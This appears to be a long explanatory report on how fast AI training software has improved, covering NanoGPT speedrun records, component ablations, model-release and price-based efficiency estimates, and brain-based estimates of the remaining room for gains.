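| 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43-fold | FlexAttention, a tool for efficiently limiting which earlier tokens the model looks at |
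| 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32-fold | Shortcuts between layers, with smaller adjustments |
| 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26-fold | Muon, a new rule for updating the network's weights |

Together these five steps made training five times faster. The other 15 steps in that period made it another three times faster, though 11 of them were improvements of less than 10%. No step in this 15-fold gain over eight months cut the time by as much as a third, and the largest step combined several changes. Each later record was an improvement of 1.3% on average.

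Nearly all of that 15-fold gain came from learning more from each token. Jordan reports that the training text fell from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of 14, so the time per token hardly changed.

The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025. It fell another 20% in the next three months, after some observers had concluded that the competition had run out of improvements. The half-year plateau was therefore poor evidence that the program was close to its limit. A contributor's account, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, lists 16 changes that each saved between half a second and four seconds. One replaced a group of 64 small parameters with 56 or 72, and the contributor could only guess why this sped up training. Most of the changes came from this contributor, who did not work in AI and had been studying language models in their spare time for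 about six months.

### Where the improvements came from

METR sorted the records by where their main idea came from, with help from an AI coding tool. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold gain, and techniques that contributors had adapted gave a further threefold gain. Ideas invented in the competition gave a 1.6-fold gain. They were also rarer early on, providing the main idea for only one of the first 20 records, compared with a third of the later ones.

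Much of the 31-fold gain therefore came from techniques published before the competition began, which contributors had to find and get to work together. The 1998 jump in integer programming had a similar cause. But published records include only successful attempts, so they can't be used to count how many trials each improvement took.

The competition's baseline was a 2024 rebuild of GPT-2 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. It already had efficient code and better training text than the original, so the competition did not start from a first working design either. The gain is larger when measured from 2019. METR cites one estimate of a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware and another of a 75-fold fall in cost. Both imply that the number of operations needed fell about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

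Some of the gain may not carry over to larger models. In October 2024 Jordan applied the then-current version of the speedrun to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the small model. Training it to match the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning cost $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same code was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. Jordan expects some of the tricks to fail at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

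### Records set by AI agents

By April 2026, AI agents shared credit with humans for four of the 77 records. METR found that all four used known or adapted ideas and that none was deep, though recent human records were not clearly different. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, a bug that every human contributor had missed. Nobody disclosed how many attempts had failed.

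Agents have continued to set records. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that an automated system cut the record time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, bringing the total speedup over the baseline to about 35-fold. On a related task, the same system reached the previous best result 1.3 times as fast.

A separate track of the competition counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the update rule and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that spent about two weeks on this track. They made around 10,000 runs, using 14,000 chip-hours, and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. When restricted to ideas that passed a novelty check, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

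Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test with 153 runs by 18 models, this time without internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, compared with 2,600 for the best human result. Claude Fable 5, the most successful model, reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap. No run produced a fundamentally new method. The models mostly found the same ideas, but the better ones experimented more carefully, for example by repeating borderline results and retesting rejected ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed.

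Known techniques that remain unused can produce large gains without new ideas. In METR's classification, borrowed and adapted ideas account for about 20-fold of the 31-fold speed-up. But the step-counting track had little room left for improvement, since the best human result was only 1.27 times as efficient as the agents' starting point.

### Starting from simpler code

A newer speedrun shows how much the baseline matters. Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026), in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, started a competition for models that make predictions from tables of data. Entrants train a model on artificial datasets until it matches a random forest, an older statistical method, on 38 real classification tasks. Eight improvements cut the training time on one chip from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speedup.

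The largest improvement made training 5.4 times as fast, a far bigger gain than any of the first 20 in the NanoGPT speedrun. It came mainly from a higher learning rate and a faster implementation of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. The baseline was taken from code written for teaching and lacked such standard methods. The first improvement was the Muon optimizer, borrowed from the NanoGPT speedrun with most of its settings unchanged. The last improvement made training 2.3 times as fast and came from an automated search by a language model, with people sometimes intervening.

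Part of the gain came from learning more from each artificial dataset, which cut the number used 22-fold. The remaining factor of about 3.7 came from processing each dataset faster.

Öztürk and colleagues also trained the improved model for about as long as the baseline had needed. They scored the models by the chance of ranking a random member of the right class above a random non-member. The baseline scored 0.807 and the improved model about 0.82, while a leading model of this type scored 0.829 without its usual extra processing. The improved model needed only 1/81 as much training to match the baseline, but with about the same amount of training it scored only modestly higher.

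### The falling cost of training GPT-2

Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), also compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 with the cost of matching it in January 2026. OpenAI rented 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week at $8 an hour each, which came to about $43,000. Karpathy's program beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

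Cheaper hardware accounts for part of this. The price per processor-hour fell from $8 to about $3, a factor of 2.7. According to their makers, the older processor could perform 420 trillion operations a second, and an H100 can perform about 990 trillion at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit. A dollar therefore bought between 6 and 13 times as much peak computing power in 2026 as it had with the older processor.

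That leaves a factor of roughly 50 to 90 for everything else, including better algorithms, better training text and fuller use of the chips. The split between hardware and software is approximate, because no program runs at a chip's peak speed and software can use 8-bit arithmetic only on chips that support it. Even so, software did more than hardware to reduce the cost.

### Removing one component at a time

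Speedruns show the total gain from a training recipe, but a single record often combines several changes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to measure the gain from each of the main innovations in language models separately. They wanted to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on published models, that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

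They began with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. These are some of the gains from the newer versions:

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Moving the normalisation step (which rescales the signals) to before each layer's main operation | 1.87-fold |
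| A modern update rule, AdamW, instead of the older SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44-fold |
| The SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | Under 1.05-fold |

Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes together and measured a 1.33-fold loss of efficiency, while the results for the individual changes implied a 3.55-fold loss. They suggest that old parts work worse in a modern design than in the designs they came from, as a 1910s engine would in a modern car. This is another effect of parts depending on each other.

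All the changes together, including the one from the LSTM to the transformer, gave only a 7.9-fold gain at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other research that innovations they did not test, such as better ways of dividing text into tokens, add less than another factor of ten. On that estimate, the total gain for small models is under 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

### Why different slopes make the gain grow

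The missing gain could appear only at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and fitted a curve to the best results for each:

loss = 1.9 + *A* × *C*^(−α)

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is a constant, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α, which determines how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

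With ten times the compute, the transformer's removable loss falls by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. For a 19% reduction, the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times its original compute. So each time the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the multiple of that compute the LSTM needs to reach the same removable loss grows 2.4-fold. If the exponents were equal, this multiple would be the same at every scale.

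The measurements fit this pattern. The transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold when it used about 10^15 FLOP to 29-fold at about 3 × 10^16. These figures come from a November 2026 revision of the paper, and the first version gave 6.3-fold and 26-fold. The advantage of most of the smaller innovations doesn't grow this way. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, and changing the update rule also made little difference to the exponent.

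One other change added no component but had a large effect that depended on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the compute to make their models about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase both about equally, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the better rule reduces the compute needed by about 7% at 10^18 FLOP, by a factor of 3.4 at 10^22 and by a factor of 7 at 10^23.

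### How far the extrapolation reaches

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, mostly from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times their total, and better training data might partly explain the difference. The first version of the paper gave 6,930-fold for the same period and 21,400-fold for the period to 2025, which is the total Forethought quotes.

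The largest training runs in the study used roughly 10^17 FLOP. The estimate extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them, so small errors in the slopes change it greatly. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still agreed with the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold.

The translation result from OpenAI provides a rough check partway along the extrapolation. The older LSTM system used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, hundreds of times as much as the largest runs by Gundlach and colleagues, and the transformer needed 61 times less. The curves from Gundlach and colleagues imply a 77-fold gap at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. The agreement is encouraging, but the comparison is loose because translation is a different task and the older system combined several networks,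 which uses extra compute. No comparable check exists near 10^22 FLOP, because nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute.

Tuning is a further source of error. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. Gundlach and colleagues reduced this risk by searching for good learning rates for each design and removing a setting that handicapped the LSTM on large datasets. They did not compare training datasets, although they cite research that found a dataset giving a tenfold gain in efficiency.

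If the slopes differ, the measured rate of progress depends on which old design is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who train the same modern transformer with more compute each year. The transformer includes an addition that doubles its efficiency at every scale. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over a transformer without the addition stays at twofold. Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year, so all the apparent progress comes from larger training runs.

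### Whether large gains need large experiments

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help both small and larger models, and compute-dependent ones, which help small models little or even harm them. In a model with 165 million parameters, three compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. Drawing on the literature, the essay estimated that compute-dependent innovations such as the transformer give gains of 10- to 50-fold or more at large scale.

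Both studies find that small models gain little from most innovations and that the transformer produced much of the total gain. But Josephson's experiments used only one size of model, so they could not measure how gains change with compute. The classification rests partly on which models adopted each innovation. The 3.5-fold figure also includes FlashAttention, which Gundlach and colleagues exclude from their measure because it saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

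The studies differ more on whether anyone could have found the transformer with little compute. Josephson calls the transformer compute-dependent and argues that discovering such innovations requires large experiments. But in tests by Gundlach and colleagues, it already had an almost eightfold advantage at 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a second at full speed. Training both designs at a few small sizes was enough to show that the advantage was growing.

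Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. The transformer result supports Davidson, although Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance which design to test. Josephson's view fits better with the history of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. It brought no gain in training efficiency in Josephson's small-scale test, and its value became clear only when models grew large enough for memory to limit them.

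## Estimates from released AI models and their prices

Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude because their training runs were small. Companies have released models of every size up to the largest, so these models are a second source of evidence on software progress. But they weren't designed as an experiment and differ in software, compute, training data and purpose all at once. Researchers have to separate the effects of these differences, often without knowing exactly how much compute a model used.

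### Following the least compute that reaches a score

The simplest approach is to choose a score on some test and follow the least training compute that has reached it. Suppose these four invented models all score about 60%:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Lowest so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 10^24 | Yes |
| B | July 2023 | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| C | January 2024 | 2 × 10^23 | Yes |
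| D | January 2025 | 10^22 | Yes |

The compute needed fell 100-fold in two years, or 10-fold a year. Model B doesn't affect this rate because it set no record, but a single wrong or missing figure for a record-setting model can change it a lot. If model D really used 10^23 FLOP, the rate drops to about threefold a year. If another developer had already reached the score in January 2023 with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and kept the figure secret, the true rate was about 5.5-fold a year. The method also tends to select underestimates, because a model is more likely to look like a record if its compute has been underestimated.

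Real records are often just as short. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release, with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. A more likely explanation is that Grok 4's developer had less efficient software than OpenAI at the time.

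### Fitting a curve to all the models

Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the releases, including those that set no record. They typically assume that each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount, *k*, to capability, and that better software also raises capability over time.

This requires a measure of capability that works for both old and new models. Most benchmarks (the standard tests for AI models) become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using this formula:

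score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if the scores of other models link their tests.

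Suppose that tenfold compute raises capability by *k* = 0.5, and that a model released a year later with the same compute is 0.4 more capable. The older software would have needed 10^(0.4/0.5), or 6.3, times as much compute to match it. If *k* were only 0.25, it would have needed 40 times as much. Halving *k* squares the estimate, so a small error in *k* can change the result a lot. Ho and colleagues based their main estimate of *k* on only 12 models from the Llama families.

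A statistical model can also go wrong if it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best software, the fitted curve will attribute some of their software advantage to compute, and the estimate of software progress will be too low. The estimate will be too high if developers with little compute are the more efficient ones. The economist Parker Whitfill raised this objection to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and Epoch AI reports that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the study found. One of the study's authors calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

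### How fast, and how uncertain

The 2024 study is also the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain. It covers models up to 2023 and only pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also used a statistical model, while Scher followed the least compute at each score. Epoch AI compiled these results and added a best guess of its own:

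| Estimate | Method | Compute efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly a statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute at each score | 16-fold (median) | |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | Includes other research | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main estimate | Statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95% intervals, across model families) |
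| The same study, simpler regression | Statistical model | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95% interval) |
| The same study, direct observation | Least compute at each score | 10-fold | 2 to 400 (spread of results) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95% interval) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess, including later training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

The central estimates of yearly improvement differ by a factor of about seven, and the difference compounds. After three years, software would be 27 times as efficient if it improved 3-fold a year and 8,000 times as efficient if it improved 20-fold a year. Epoch AI's 80% interval alone ranges from 8-fold to 125,000-fold over three years. The estimates also share much of their data and many of their assumptions, so their rough agreement on "several-fold a year" is weaker evidence than eight independent results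 would be.

Most of these figures describe downward gains, but Epoch AI also offers a rough upward comparison between two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute. The small model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, did much better on a test of general knowledge than GPT-3, from 2020. Epoch AI looked at how scores rose with compute in other GPT models and inferred that software improved 2- to 5-fold a year. This is one pair of models on one test, but it suggests that upward progress has also been fast.

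### Compute and software at the frontier

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) seem to reach a very different conclusion. They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They then estimated how much of each model's result came from its compute, its release period and its developer, and treated the rest as specific to the model.

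A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. At equal compute, the log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last period than for models from the first. The software progress that developers shared therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this progress was equivalent to increasing compute about 3.5-fold a year, which agrees well with the lower estimates in the table.

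Researchers disagree about how much this mattered compared with compute. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first period in their data, Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute, and they calculated that this increase alone was enough to explain the whole improvement. They conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

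The 5,000-fold figure probably exaggerates how fast leading developers increased their compute, because it starts from Llama 2. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, four months earlier. A common estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 4 × 10^27, which is about 200 times as much. Both are outsiders' estimates, because OpenAI published neither figure. When Mertens and colleagues removed the models with such estimates, they still found that compute mattered most, so their conclusion doesn't depend on GPT-4.5 alone.

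The 7.5-fold figure is also less certain than it looks, because it depends heavily on which models the regression includes:

| Models included | Number of models | Shared software gain implied by the regression |
|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers only | 122 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, less compute than the median | 61 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, more compute than the median | 61 | 51-fold |

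The 2.2-fold and 1.7-fold gains are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. Most of the 809 models are variants of 211 base models, so the full sample contains less independent information than 809 unrelated models would.

Differences between developers were larger than the shared gain. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, at equal compute, Microsoft and Nvidia were about 61 times as efficient as small developers, while DeepSeek, which has a reputation for efficient training, was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a mathematics test, this ratio rose to 186, perhaps because some developers had trained their models specifically for mathematics.

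These differences support Whitfill's objection, since some developers have better software than others. Part of the measured progress at a fixed score may therefore come from a more efficient developer entering the comparison rather than from a new invention that year.

### Small models that learn from large ones

Mertens and colleagues also looked at the smallest models that could reach a modest score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correction for guessing. The training compute needed fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold among all developers. Averaged over the full two and a half years of data, these are declines of about 5-fold and 36-fold a year.

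The 50-fold figure compares the training compute of Google's Flan UL2, 10^23.1 FLOP, with that of Nvidia's Minitron 4B, 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made Minitron by removing most of the parameters from a 15-billion-parameter model and using the original model to retrain what was left. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula that Mertens and colleagues use. If that compute is included, Minitron needed almost six times as much as Flan UL2, so there is no gain.

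Whether to count the compute used to train the large model depends on the question. Developers can distill many small models from one large model, so the total compute per small model falls as they reuse it. DistilBERT used about 3% of the compute that BERT had needed. Training BERT and one such model takes about 103% of BERT's compute, while training BERT and ten such models takes about 130%, or 13% per small model. The 3% figure is the relevant one for someone who already has access to the large model. Distillation therefore lets developers copy an existing capability with little compute, which matters for how quickly the capability spreads.

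A small model distilled from a large one is much weaker evidence that the large model was far from optimal. If the only known way to train the small model starts with the large one, nobody has found a cheaper way to reach the capability for the first time. Counting distillation as progress towards an optimum would leave out the cost of training the large model.

The distinction becomes less clear when developers use older models to write exercises, check answers or select useful text for training a better one. The new model may exceed the capabilities of all earlier models, as well as match them with less computation. Its training still depends on earlier computation, but so does all research that builds on earlier models.

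### Better data and better test scores

Training data may explain much of the gap between the small gains from new designs and the large gains in released models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that changes to the network and the training algorithm could explain such a large gain. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it written by other models and aimed at tasks the developers care about. Microsoft trained its Phi models on such synthetic text, which may help explain its high efficiency in the comparison between developers.

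Better data could also explain why models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which scale-dependent improvements cannot easily explain. But some studies still found fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data. These exclusions are unreliable because developers rarely say exactly what they trained on.

Counting only FLOP leaves out the cost of data. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. If a company halves its training compute by paying experts to write better examples, its measured efficiency doubles even if the total cost stays the same. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from spending money on data instead of compute.

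Training after the main run causes a similar problem. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that this raised training efficiency about 10-fold on science and mathematics tests for early reasoning models. These models use more compute for each answer, which offsets part of the compute saved in training. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out for this reason, but several of the other estimates include some.

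Developers can also improve a score without making the model more useful. They may train for the style of question on a popular test, or the questions may leak into the training text. Newer models have had more chance to benefit from both, so progress measured at a fixed score will look too fast. Epoch AI thinks this calls for only a modest correction, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

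### The price of a fixed level of performance

Developers publish their prices more often than their training compute, so prices give a longer and more complete record. In a report for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023, or 13-fold a year.

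Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, in their summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% for an average of 30 cents a question. (They call it o3, but OpenAI's release on the date they give was the smaller o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The price in this example fell about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

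Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games, but not steadily. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of reaching a fixed score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score. Roodman and Bye estimate an initial rate of 75-fold a year, which slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. If the slowdown was steady, the price fell about 350-fold in those two years. Each new level of performance started out expensive and quickly became cheaper, which resembles the early burst of improvement that the records for older technologies were too short to show. But the fast early decline may partly reflect business strategy, because the first company to offer a capability can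 charge a premium until competitors catch up. The price then falls even if the technology stays the same.

Roodman also compared AI with four older technologies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists the years that each series covers. The comparison is between exponential rates, so "four times faster" means that the price of AI halved four times as often. That gives these approximate halving times:

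| Technology | Years covered | How many times faster AI's price fell | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2021–2026 | | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | 13 months |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 20 months |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 5 years |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 15 years |

The gap is too large for modest errors to close, but the comparison favours AI in several ways. It compares five years of AI with decades of the other technologies, whose fastest years are averaged with slower ones. Farmer and Lafond's data, for example, gave a halving time of about ten months for DNA sequencing. The figures for AI before 2023 are based on coarser evidence. A fixed test score may also be worth less once better models exist and developers have learned to train for the test, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity has the same use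 in any year.

### What a price includes besides software

The price of an answer depends on how many tokens the model writes, the efficiency of the software, the cost of chips and electricity, how fully the company uses its chips, and how much profit or loss it accepts. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the price per token of matching various older models fell between 9- and 900-fold a year. Prices per token can mislead when a model with cheaper tokens needs far more of them. Roodman avoids this problem by using the cost per question.

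A lower price doesn't necessarily mean that a model was cheaper to train. A developer can train a small model on far more text than is most efficient for training, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. This raises training compute but lowers the price of each answer.

The decline is also much slower for a typical model than for the cheapest one. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated how the relation between list price and capability changed from month to month across the models on sale. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. In the first seven months of 2026 it did not fall. Individual models hardly changed in price, and the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

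Both results can be right. Roodman tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score, so one very efficient release can bring the whole series down. Zhu's index also includes the many models that cost more than they need to. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's lowest prices, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

Zhu's work also shows a weakness in any estimate that uses a capability scale. Six of the benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under two of the three statistical treatments it cut the contribution of rising capability to about half. Estimates of training efficiency have the same weakness, because they depend on how far apart two models are on the scale as well as on which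 is better.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the part of the price decline that comes from software. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To reduce the effect of profit margins, the researchers looked at models whose weights anyone can download, since many companies compete to run them. They then divided the price decline for these models by the fall in hardware prices. This left a software gain of about 3-fold a year, or between half and two-thirds of the total decline on a logarithmic scale. That estimate still includes gains from distillation and from training aimed at the tests.

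## How much room is left, judged against brains and physics

Past gains in AI software don't show how much further it could improve, so forecasters compare AI with a learner known to work, the human brain. Davidson and Houlden asked in an August 2025 report for Forethought how far software will be from its effective limit when developers train the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They estimated the distance from that AI to the brain, then added the distance from the brain to the limit, which gave the range of 6 to 16 OOMs.

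### From the first research AI to the brain

Suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so thirty years of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Davidson and Houlden assume that developers will train the first research-automating AI with 10^28 FLOP. Its training would then take 10,000 times (4 orders of magnitude) as much computation as a human's.

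This comparison is fair only if both learners end up equally capable, so Davidson and Houlden assume that each operation is as useful for AI research in the trained AI as in an expert's brain. If the AI's operations were more useful, some of the extra training would have gone toward extra ability, and the true efficiency gap would be smaller. To allow for uncertainty about both training and brains, they widen their estimate of the gap to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude.

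*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure, estimating that language models learn "very roughly" 100,000 times less efficiently than people. It calculates this the same way, by dividing training compute by the brain's computation, so the agreement adds little independent support.

### From the brain to the limit

People are probably not the most efficient learners possible. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on human learning:

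| Improvement | Gain | Argument | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 10- to 100,000-fold | People don't live long enough to make full use of their synapses | Scaling law for language models |
| More relevant data | 3- to 10-fold | An AI expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused learning | Hours in a day, then a guess |
| Better data | 3- to 300-fold | Good teaching speeds up learning, and AI could prepare even better material | Guess |
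| Freedom from biological constraints | 3- to 100-fold | Signals in the brain are slow, and each synapse can adjust only to what happens nearby | Guess |
| Human variation | 3- to 10-fold | Combining the best mutations might add more than 100 IQ points | Rough calculation |
| Better learning rules | 3- to 30-fold | Evolution searches blindly and often misses the best solution | Guess |
| Coordination | 3- to 10-fold | AI systems could share their internal states instead of using language | Guess |

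Multiplying the lower ends gives 10 × 3^6, or 7,290, which is just under 4 OOMs. Multiplying the upper ends gives 9 × 10^13, or about 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden originally gave the upper total as 12 OOMs, and corrected it after a reader checked the calculation.

They then cut the top of the range to 10 OOMs, because 14 seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between the AI and the brain gives the published total of 6 to 16.

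The cut is a judgement, and the arithmetic could support a different cut. If the seven factors were independent, and every value in each range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the total would have an 80% chance of falling between about 7 and 11 OOMs. A total near 4 or 14 would be very unlikely, because all seven factors would have to be near the same end of their ranges.

But the factors are probably not independent. If better teaching helps a learner get more from each example, it also eases the shortage of data. Gundlach and colleagues measured such an overlap in transformers, where four changes together gave less than a quarter of the orders of magnitude that their separate effects implied. An overlap that large would reduce 14 OOMs to about 3, so removing double counting could take away far more than 4 OOMs. The seven factors may overlap by a different amount, though, because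 the four changes were small parts of one design.

Coordination also doesn't quite belong in the product with the other factors, because it raises what a large team can achieve, while they describe how efficiently one system learns.

### The undertrained brain

More data accounts for up to 5 of the 14 OOMs, more than any other factor. The argument starts from the Chinchilla rule, which is that developers make the best use of compute when they train a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses. If each counts as a parameter, the brain should learn from 2 × 10^15 data points. Davidson and Houlden assume that it takes in one per second, or about 10^9 in thirty years, which is too few by a factor of two million.

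A much smaller network could then use the same compute better by learning from many more examples. A calculation from the Chinchilla results suggests that such a network could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

Taken literally, this means about 3 × 10^19 FLOP would be enough to match an adult human. Eight H100 chips at full speed could do that in about an hour, less time than Karpathy's program needed to match GPT-2. By the 20-to-1 rule, the network would have around half a billion parameters, about one for every 200,000 synapses in the brain. The extra examples seem very unlikely to make up for so much lost size. Davidson and Houlden concede that brains may follow a completely different rule, but still find it very plausible that short lives leave the brain undertrained.

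Counting synapses as parameters is also disputed. A commenter on *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT 5* argued that the brain probably has fewer than 100 trillion effective parameters, because many synapses stay close to their random starting values. The essay's author replied that language models also start from random values, and asked why the brain should be worse at training its connections. If the commenter is right, the brain is less undertrained than the calculation implies.

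### What the orders of magnitude mean

Davidson and Houlden mean their range to describe how much more capability better software could get from the same amount of compute. If software became 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain, training with 10^24 FLOP would produce a system that a learner as efficient as the brain would need 10^34 FLOP to match. Nobody knows what such a system could do, because no brain has ever had that much training.

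The downward reading would be absurd, because ten orders of magnitude below 10^24 FLOP is 10^14 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a tenth of a second.

### Measurements and guesses

Few of the inputs are measurements. The number of synapses is a rough biological estimate, and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from experiments on language models. The estimate of 10^15 FLOP a second for the brain is a judgement from indirect evidence. The 10^28 FLOP is an assumption about a future system, and Davidson and Houlden call the comparison based on it "a very toy calculation".

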